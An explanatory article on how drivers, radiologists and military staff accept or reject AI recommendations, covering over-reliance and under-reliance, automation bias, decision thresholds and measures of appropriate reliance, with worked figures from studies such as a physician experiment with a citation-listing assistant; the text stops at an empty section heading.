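# Human acceptance or rejection of AI recommendations in autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and military command

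## What does it mean to accept or reject an AI recommendation?

An AI recommendation is a judgement or action that an artificial intelligence system proposes and that a person may follow or overrule. That person is the operator, who may be a driver, a doctor, an intelligence analyst or a military commander. Much of the AI in hospitals and military headquarters consists of decision-support systems, which propose or rank options and leave the decision to a person. A car that steers itself under a driver's supervision also makes recommendations, though less obviously, because it doesn't show a list of options on a screen. Each manoeuvre amounts to a proposal because the driver can let it continue or interrupt it.

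The AI can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject its recommendation, which gives four possible outcomes. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling or ignoring it when it is right. The operator rarely knows which of these she is doing when she decides. Accepting a recommendation also means quite different things in a car, a clinic and a headquarters.

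### A driver and a car that steers itself

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual, describes how a driver enables the feature in a menu while the car is in park and later starts it on the road by pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel. The car then steers, accelerates, brakes, stops at traffic lights and changes lanes without the driver's confirmation. If it begins to move left to pass a lorry, a driver who approves does nothing, while one who disapproves presses the brake, presses the scroll button or turns the wheel. The turn signal may not cancel a lane change already in progress.

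Accepting a recommendation in the car therefore means doing nothing. The controls register no difference between a driver who checks the mirror, judges the gap sufficient and lets the car proceed, and a driver who never looks. A driver can also intervene without taking over, by pressing the accelerator lightly to help the car through a hesitation or by lowering its maximum speed.

A driver has to watch the road to check the proposal. The touchscreen shows nearby vehicles, kerbs and pedestrians, but Tesla cautions that it may not show everything the system takes into account, and tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection. The driver can have very little time to check. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal.

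Doing nothing counts as acceptance only for a while. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is attentive, and if she ignores a series of escalating warnings and does not resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its flashers and slows to a stop. Five such lapses, which Tesla calls "strikeouts", suspend the feature for a week. Taking over never counts against the driver, but it may not always be final. A software version from September 2026 can switch the system on by itself when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking may not be enough. *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (Gear Live, 2026) reports that it can also do so when the software classifies the driver as heavily distracted or her takeover as accidental.

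How much a driver has to supervise depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, provides the standard scale. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1, driver assistance, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, and the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions, but the driver must resume control when the car signals a takeover request. At Level 4, high automation, the car drives itself in set conditions without needing a human to take over. At Level 5, full automation, it is no longer limited to set conditions. SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car as a whole. It also defines the driver's role by how the feature is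 designed, not by what the driver does, so a driver who stops watching the road still has that role but is neglecting it.

The German carmakers Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' November 2026 trade report, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. BMW cited weak demand for leaving the feature out of the new 7 Series but is still developing it, writes Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Volkswagen, by contrast, has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027, Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

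Meanwhile, Level 2 and Level 4 systems have both expanded. Mercedes now has a Level 2 system that drives from one address to another while the driver keeps watch. Bierenkoven describes trying it in San Francisco in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Driverless taxis, the usual example of Level 4, are spreading on three continents and recently started on the Las Vegas Strip, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Unlike passengers in these taxis, who have no manoeuvres to approve, drivers supervising Level 2 systems have more to approve than ever, most of them correct.

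### A radiologist and a marked scan

Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, is reading a screening mammogram, a set of breast X-rays from a woman without symptoms. Software has circled a cluster of small white specks and scored how suspicious it looks. The radiologist examines the images, compares them with those from earlier years, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

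Some products show the AI's circle when the radiologist opens the images, and others show it only after she has finished her own reading. The order affects what acceptance means, because a radiologist who sees the circle at the start forms her opinion with the AI's answer in view, while one who sees it later decides whether to revise an opinion she already has. She accepts the recommendation by treating the circled specks as suspicious and recalling the patient, and rejects it by judging them harmless and reporting the scan as normal. She can also partly accept it, for instance by agreeing that something is there and asking for an ultrasound before deciding how worried to be.

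A person can agree with an AI without relying on it. If the radiologist would have recalled this patient anyway, the AI's circle did not change her decision. Observers can tell agreement from reliance only if they know what she thought beforehand, which makes reliance hard to measure.

A scan with no circle means the software found nothing. The radiologist accepts that result by moving on, much as the driver accepts a lane change by sitting still. But she ordinarily has to act to complete the case, because nothing goes into the patient's record as a finding until a doctor signs the report.

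### An officer and a nominated target

In military language, something can be a target before anyone has decided to attack it. In a reservation printed in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, the United States defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy and is under consideration "for possible engagement or other action". NATO's own definition is wider and includes areas, persons and groups of people. Nominating a target means proposing that it be considered for such action.

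The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir. It combines data from more than 150 kinds of sensor, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how one Army version uses computer vision to help soldiers identify and choose targets, then supports the chain of command's process for approving a strike.

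Several people handle a detection before it leads to a strike. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* sets out a procedure for a large US Army formation in which a detection, such as a rocket launcher, appears at the same time to an artillery intelligence officer and to imagery analysts. They vet it against three documents that the commander has approved in advance: a list of the kinds of target most worth hitting, standards for selecting targets, and a table of guidance on how to attack each kind. A detection that passes goes to a digital workbench, where it receives a priority, and then to the software that directs artillery fire. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff places the commander's decision fourth among the six phases of the wider targeting cycle, after setting objectives, developing targets and analyzing the available weapons.

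Each person in this sequence accepts a different part of the recommendation. The analyst accepts that the object is a launcher, the intelligence officer that it meets the commander's standards, and the commander that a strike is worthwhile. A nomination can be rejected at any of these points, or by neglect if it stays at the bottom of the queue. The arrangement gives several chances to catch a mistake, but it also means that the person with the most authority may see the least raw evidence and may mistake subordinates' approval for a check that the subordinates did not make.

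The speed of decisions limits how closely a person can examine a recommendation before accepting it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET as saying that the stated goal for Maven is to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". One person taking them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, though this is a goal, not a measured rate, and a staff would share the work. Sandboxx reports that an American admiral, speaking about the 2026 war with Iran, said humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. Humans can make the final decision at almost any speed, so the statement doesn't establish how much examination comes first.

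### How the three sectors differ

The table compares a driver using Level 2 automation, a radiologist reading a marked scan and a headquarters handling a nominated target. Verification cost is the time, effort and information an operator needs to check a recommendation independently.

| | Supervising driver | Radiologist | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default if nobody acts | The car continues its manoeuvre; after ignored warnings it slows to a stop | No signed report; the patient waits | Normally no strike; the nomination stays in the queue |
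| Time available | Seconds, sometimes less | Usually minutes; days or weeks if more tests are needed | Minutes or less for a moving target, days or longer for a fixed one |
| Verification cost | Low for each glance, but continuous | Moderate for a second look at the images, high for a biopsy | Often high: other sensors, other analysts, seldom anyone on the spot |
| Feedback on errors | Immediate after a crash or near miss; almost none after a needless takeover | Weeks after a needless recall; months or years after a missed cancer | Patchy: an assessment may confirm the hit but not what the target was |
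| Who bears the harm | Driver, passengers, other road users | The patient | People at or near the target; friendly forces if staff dismiss a real threat |
| Who is answerable | Usually the driver | The doctor who signs, and the hospital | The commander who approves, and others in the chain |

The default matters most when people stop paying attention. A distracted driver accepts whatever the car does next. A distracted radiologist or staff officer should in theory only cause a delay, but a tired radiologist with forty scans left still has to sign something, and signing what the software suggests may take the least effort. The same is true of an officer who can approve a nomination with a click but must write a justification to refuse it. Some air-defence weapons also have an automatic mode in which they fire unless the crew intervenes, which puts the crew in much the same position as the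 driver.

Drivers and commanders get less feedback when they wrongly reject an AI recommendation than when they wrongly accept one. A driver who brakes because she doubts the car never finds out whether it would have coped, and a commander who declines a strike may never learn what was in the building. They therefore have few chances to correct their under-reliance. Doctors get better feedback, though slowly, because a cancer they wrongly dismissed tends to become apparent eventually.

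American practice often holds the driver responsible for mistakes, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, another CSET study. Drivers are also more likely to be hurt by their own errors than doctors or commanders, whose decisions mostly put other people at risk.

### Trust, reliance and the names of the errors

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still use for its definitions, separates trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. It defines trust as an attitude, the confidence that a machine or another person will further one's aims when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. A doctor who distrusts the software may still follow it because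 the waiting room is full, and a driver may trust her car completely but steer it herself because she likes driving.

Calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on the AI and how reliable the AI is in the case at hand. Lee and See use the term for trust, and add a second measure, resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do. A driver who trusts the automation equally on an empty motorway and in a construction zone has poor resolution, even if her average level of trust is about right.

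Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn and colleagues use the term more broadly to mean any over-reliance, and give an example that involved no AI. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office showed money missing from local branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because people believed the system despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

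A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In a clinic, recalling a healthy patient because of a false mark by the software is a commission error, and missing a tumour that the software left unmarked is an omission error.

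Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system too little. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had driven past exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Complacency and automation bias overlap, and researchers disagree about whether they are separate. Roughly, a complacent operator isn't looking, while a biased one may see the contrary evidence and discount it.

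Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm even when the algorithm does better. A radiologist shows it if she would recall a patient because a colleague had circled a spot, but ignores the same circle from software with a better record. People can also reject good advice for other reasons. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who refused automated controllers. The operators clearly under-relied on the controllers, but their refusal alone does not show why.

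Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation, where researchers began studying these errors systematically in the 1990s as automation took over more cockpit work. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularised the terms misuse and disuse, roughly over-reliance and under-reliance, in 1997. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias in the same decade. In one simulator experiment from this line of research, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert, and would only have reduced it to idle.

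## How is miscalibrated acceptance measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by observing what people do with advice that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. They can then sort each decision into one of the four outcomes. Interviews alone can mislead researchers, who would have concluded from them that the pilots treated the engine alert cautiously.

| Outcome | Supervising driver | Radiologist | Headquarters |
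|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (appropriate reliance) | Lets a safe lane change proceed | Recalls a woman whose marked specks are cancer | Approves a strike on a real launcher |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Brakes out of a safe lane change | Reports the marked cancer as normal | Dismisses a real launcher |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | Lets the car move into an occupied lane | Recalls a healthy woman because of a harmless mark | Approves a strike on a lorry marked as a launcher |
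| Wrong advice rejected (appropriate reliance) | Steers back out of the occupied lane | Judges the harmless mark harmless | Recognises the lorry |

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is of little use on its own. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that answers ten yes-or-no questions, seven of them correctly, and a person who accepts seven of its answers. With the same 70% acceptance rate, she could make ten correct decisions by accepting the seven right answers and overruling the three wrong ones, or only four by accepting all three wrong answers and overruling three right ones. If she accepted seven answers at random, she would make 5.8 correct decisions on average, fewer than the AI would alone.

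Final accuracy can mislead in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues compare two hypothetical design changes that use the same AI and each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first makes people more selective, so they accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. The second makes them accept 90% of the advice, and all their rejections are mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would rate the two designs equally.

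*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right, so the experimenters also needed other measures.

### When should an operator accept?

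Sorting decisions by outcome can misclassify a sensible decision that turned out badly. Whether the operator should accept the advice depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the advice is right, given everything the operator knows about the case. Let Ca be the loss from following wrong advice and Cr the loss from rejecting right advice, both measured against what the correct decision would have cost. If she accepts, she loses Ca with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × Ca. If she rejects, her expected loss is p × Cr. Accepting is better when

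(1 − p) × Ca < p × Cr, which rearranges to p > Ca / (Ca + Cr).

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, a person should accept any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be right. If one mistake is more harmful than the other, the threshold can be almost any probability.

In one invented example, a radiologist is deciding whether to recall a patient after software has flagged a possible cancer. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/101, so she should recall the patient if the chance of cancer is above about 1%. In another, a commander is deciding whether to approve a strike. If hitting the wrong target is 100 times as bad as passing up a real one, the threshold is 100/101, so he should approve only if he is about 99% sure. These ratios are easy to dispute. If the target is a launcher about to fire on his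 own troops, passing it up might be as bad as hitting the wrong target, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

A low threshold can justify following advice that is usually wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 women attend screening and 50 have cancer. The software flags 45 of those 50, along with 995 healthy women, so a flag is right about 4% of the time. If a missed cancer does 100 times as much harm as a needless recall, a radiologist with no other information should still follow every flag, because the 995 needless recalls do 995 units of harm and missing the 45 cancers would do 4,500. A researcher who scored each case by whether the flag was right would still record 995 instances of over-reliance.

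When the software finds nothing, wrongly accepting its result is the more harmful error, because it means missing a cancer. The radiologist should therefore accept only if she is about 99% sure that the scan is clear. This threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because cancer is rare among women without symptoms.

A driver has no time for such calculations, and the consequences of a wrong decision change from one second to the next. Braking during a safe manoeuvre does almost no harm on an empty road, so it is reasonable to intervene at the slightest doubt. In dense traffic, braking may itself cause a crash, so she needs a stronger reason to intervene.

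### Spotting bad advice and being willing to reject it

An operator can go wrong because she can't tell good advice from bad, or because she is too ready or too reluctant to reject it. Signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments pick out signals from noise, separates these two problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The signal here is wrong advice. Sensitivity is how well the operator distinguishes wrong advice from right, and the response criterion is how suspicious she must be before she rejects advice.

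Imagine an analyst who rejects 60% of wrong target nominations and 10% of right ones. After a mistaken strike she becomes warier, and now rejects 85% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. She catches more errors, but she is no better at recognising them. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, makes this visible:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

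Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The analyst's d′ is about 1.5 both before and after the strike, so only her criterion changed.

The threshold formula shows where the criterion should be, but it can't raise sensitivity, which requires better evidence, more skill or more time to look.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation but measure how much each failing reduces performance. They were responding to a contradiction in earlier experiments. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too rarely. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as following the AI too much.

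Their solution is to compare real people with ideal decision-makers. They define the level of reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when its answer differs from her own, and then calculate four scores:

- R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the better bet.
- R₀ is the score from siding with the same party every time, whichever of the two does better overall.
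- Rm is the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- B is the score that the participants actually achieved.

The loss from relying too much or too little is (R − Rm) / (R − R₀). The loss from siding with the AI in the wrong cases is (Rm − B) / (R − R₀). If R were 80, R₀ 70, Rm 78 and B 72, the losses would be 0.2 and 0.6. Urging these participants to trust the AI more, or less, would address only a quarter of their shortfall.

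Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's accuracy may only need to be shown the figure, whereas people who know it but choose badly may need clearer displays or a stronger reason to think each case through. Their method also distinguishes small misjudgments from large ones. Someone who sides with the AI when it is only slightly less likely to be right than they are loses little expected accuracy, but a tally of outcomes counts this as a full error.

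### Two ratios for a change of mind

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance from mere agreement by asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer, then letting them revise their own.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person and the AI start out both right or both wrong, because nobody can tell there whom she relied on. The remaining four give two ratios:

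- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which she was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, out of all cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and a person who never changes their own answer scores the reverse.

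Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants adopted correct advice in 30% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong. When the software highlighted the words that influenced its classification, the first figure rose to 39%, while the second barely changed. The increase was borderline significant. The task was also hard, and people working alone scored about 55%, little better than guessing.

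Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation alters the behaviour under study. People may cling to an answer they have already given, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may partly explain why participants in their experiment relied little on the AI. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step method.

This method suits radiology software that reveals its marks after the doctor's own reading. It is poorly suited to driving, because nobody can ask a driver before each lane change what she would do on her own, or tell from a log of her interventions which ones were necessary. In a military headquarters, staff could record a judgement before seeing the AI's target nomination, but they may never learn the truth about the target, and without it they cannot calculate either ratio.

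### Forty-six doctors and an assistant that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the two ratios to study CORA, a language-model assistant for doctors. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and lists the passages it used. In the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can host on its own computers.

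Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past their specialist training, answered 16 written questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers asked them to judge the sources separately from whether they thought CORA was right. They hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a prestigious title wouldn't sway anyone, and did not tell the physicians that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

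Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The physicians were initially wrong, and CORA right, in 171 cases. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%. They were initially right, and CORA wrong, in 48 cases. They kept their own answer in 31 of these, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%. The physicians clearly did not defer to CORA every time, but they rejected its correct advice in about a third of the first group of cases and accepted its wrong advice in about a third of the second.

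Chanda and colleagues then divided the cases by whether the physician had judged at least one source supportive.

| | A source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong, when a source seemed to support its answer. With apparent support, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases (65%), compared with 2 of 25 (8%) without it. They followed right advice 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without it. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was therefore only 12 percentage points with support, compared with 26 without it. This looks more like a shift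 in criterion (how willing they were to accept advice) than a gain in sensitivity (how well they told right advice from wrong).

The physicians reasonably took the sources seriously. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when a majority judged that the sources supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer.

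Scepticism also led to errors, though the paper emphasises them less. The right-hand column covers 75 disagreements. CORA was right in 50 of them, and the physicians rejected its advice in 33 of those 50. If wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it had been equally harmful, the threshold for following CORA would have been a 50% chance that it was right, and the physicians would have done better to follow it even when its sources looked weak.

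The figures on resistance rest on very few decisions. Physicians resisted 35% of the 23 apparently supported mistakes (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%), and resisting three more would have raised this to 48%. The physicians also judged whether the sources were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer rather than the sources, and then read the sources generously. A proper test would assign good, irrelevant and missing citations at random. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the rise in accuracy could come from a second look.

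### Trust ratings, self-confidence and artificial error rates

What people say about how much they trust an AI is only loosely related to what they do with its advice, though it is easier to collect than records of their behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

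Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was right.

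Participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower, after adjustment for other factors, so as a group they noticed something was wrong. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). These figures give a d′ of just under 1, with a clear leaning towards acceptance. The lower ratings and the acceptances may have come from different people, so the results don't show that individual participants recognised a recommendation as wrong and accepted it anyway.

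Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, so some of the rejections may not have been decisions. Excluding those answers, the share of correct advice rejected falls to 13%, and the share of wrong advice accepted rises slightly to 52%. The sample was also a poor match for the task, since nurses do not ordinarily make all the diagnoses or prescribe independently in primary care.

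A person can reject right advice without distrusting the AI. In the CORA experiment, physicians refused right advice 61 times. Some may have doubted CORA, while others may have trusted it but felt sure of their own answer. Relative AI reliance is the same in both cases, although better evidence of CORA's accuracy might help only the doubters. Trust ratings don't fully resolve this, because people who doubt their own ability to use an AI safely may report that they distrust the AI, as Choudhury and colleagues note. Researchers can learn more by measuring reliance, trust and related factors together. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for example, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions and compared both reliance ratios with the doctors' trust in the AI, general attitude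 to technology and sense of being in control.

Laboratory AI also tends to be wrong far more often than any system a hospital would buy. The recommendations in the nurses' study were right only 48% of the time. The hotel-review software was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them, because rare errors leave few cases for measuring whether people reject wrong advice. In the CORA experiment, where the errors were not planted and occurred in about one decision in eight, only 48 of 736 decisions involved a physician who was initially right and then received wrong advice.

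The number of harmful acceptances in a laboratory study therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold in the clinic. In the nurses' study, 26 of every 100 recommendations were both wrong and accepted. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time and people still accepted half of its mistakes, the figure would be 2.5. But the proportion they accept might well change too. People have reason to stay alert when they see an error every few minutes, but may stop looking if they see only one a month. So a laboratory study can overestimate how many mistakes people accept in the clinic while underestimating how likely they are to accept each one.

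## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

People tend to stop checking a system that rarely fails. Psychologists have studied this decline in attention since the early 1990s, and it is the best understood of several causes of over-reliance. Some causes of over-reliance also produce under-reliance. For example, a person who judges an AI by experience can trust it too much after a run of successes or too little after one conspicuous mistake.

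### Attention drifts from a steady system

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer by hand and manage the fuel in a simplified flight simulation while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to notice any faults the computer missed. Those whose computer caught the same share of faults throughout noticed about a third of the ones it missed, while those whose computer alternated between good and poor performance noticed about four-fifths. Consistency itself seems to have made people less watchful, since some in the first group had a computer that caught barely more than half the faults.

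Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants whose only job was monitoring detected almost every failure. They also report that researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with experienced pilots and with much rarer failures, and got the same result. So attention drifts mostly towards other work, even when people are experienced.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought these findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue that complacency and automation bias both come from withdrawing attention from the raw information. The operator may not look at it, or may look without taking it in. A camera can confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not that the driver is taking in what is there.

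People who pay less attention to a reliable machine aren't necessarily careless. An operator with four tasks wastes effort by checking an almost perfect machine as often as an unreliable one, and Lee and See cite the argument that people may reasonably balance the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Complacency also doesn't seem to be a fixed personality trait. In one experiment Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of the failures, while low scorers caught only 19%.

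### An aid takes the place of looking

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that appears to be the one she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

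On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unprompted events, and students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% on average when it was right 94% of the time, so overrating it does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question afterwards, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their behaviour to themselves.

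The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. If students kept responding to the aid in the same way, it would have improved the total score as long as it failed on less than about a fifth of events. Following it was sensible if every event mattered equally, but would be dangerous if the aid's failures included the engine fires.

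People also accept wrong advice outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Checking takes effort

Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing across the screen, but many recommendations take much longer to verify. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnostic one in which verifying the advice was complex. Human-factors researchers had long believed that the bias arose only when people were doing several tasks at once. Only six of the studies concerned health care, however, and few reported whether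 the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's advice. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Their over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

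A simple calculation shows why better AI can weaken the case for checking. Suppose an operator will accept a recommendation unless a check exposes an error. With p (the chance that the advice is right) and Ca (the loss from following wrong advice) as before, let d be the probability that a check exposes an error if there is one, and V the verification cost. A check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × Ca > V.

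If following wrong advice does as much harm as losing ten hours of work, and a check always exposes an error, each check is worth up to six minutes when the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, but only 36 seconds when it is wrong once in 1,000. At the lower error rate, an operator who needs two minutes to check properly would be right to stop checking, and would then accept every remaining error. That may be tolerable when an error wastes a few hours, but much less so when it causes a death.

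Workload and time pressure should make people check advice even less often. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, several tasks compete for their attention and their shift is nearly over.

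Experiments do not always support this. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants used software that warned of unsafe prescriptions. They missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but harder tasks and interruptions did not affect how often they made these mistakes. Perhaps they were already checking so little that interruptions could hardly reduce it further. Lack of time can also cause under-reliance. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automated system but not have time to switch it on.

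### Trust follows experience, but unevenly

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A driver may trust her car because it has handled her commute for a year, because she understands how its cameras detect lanes, or because the manufacturer sold it for motorway driving.

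Once people have some experience with automation, their trust usually depends most on its performance. In two experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators of a simulated plant based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Before then, people may rely on a description of what the automation is for, so a product's name or a salesman's promise can lead them to trust it more than its performance justifies.

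Lee and See cite evidence that people's trust in automation depends most on its worst behaviour, rather than its average behaviour. They also cite evidence that a small unpredictable fault reduces trust more than a large constant error, because people can learn to compensate for the constant error. People who begin with an unreliable system continue to trust it less and use it less after it improves.

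Distrust can then perpetuate itself, especially with systems that act rather than advise. A radiologist who distrusts the software can still notice when its marks on a scan turn out to be right, but a driver who stops using the automation no longer sees it succeed.

Whether people rely on automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. Lee and See describe experiments in which operators tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation, and automatic control when the reverse was true. After a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge how they compare with the automation. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance copied their own.

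### False alarms teach people to ignore warnings

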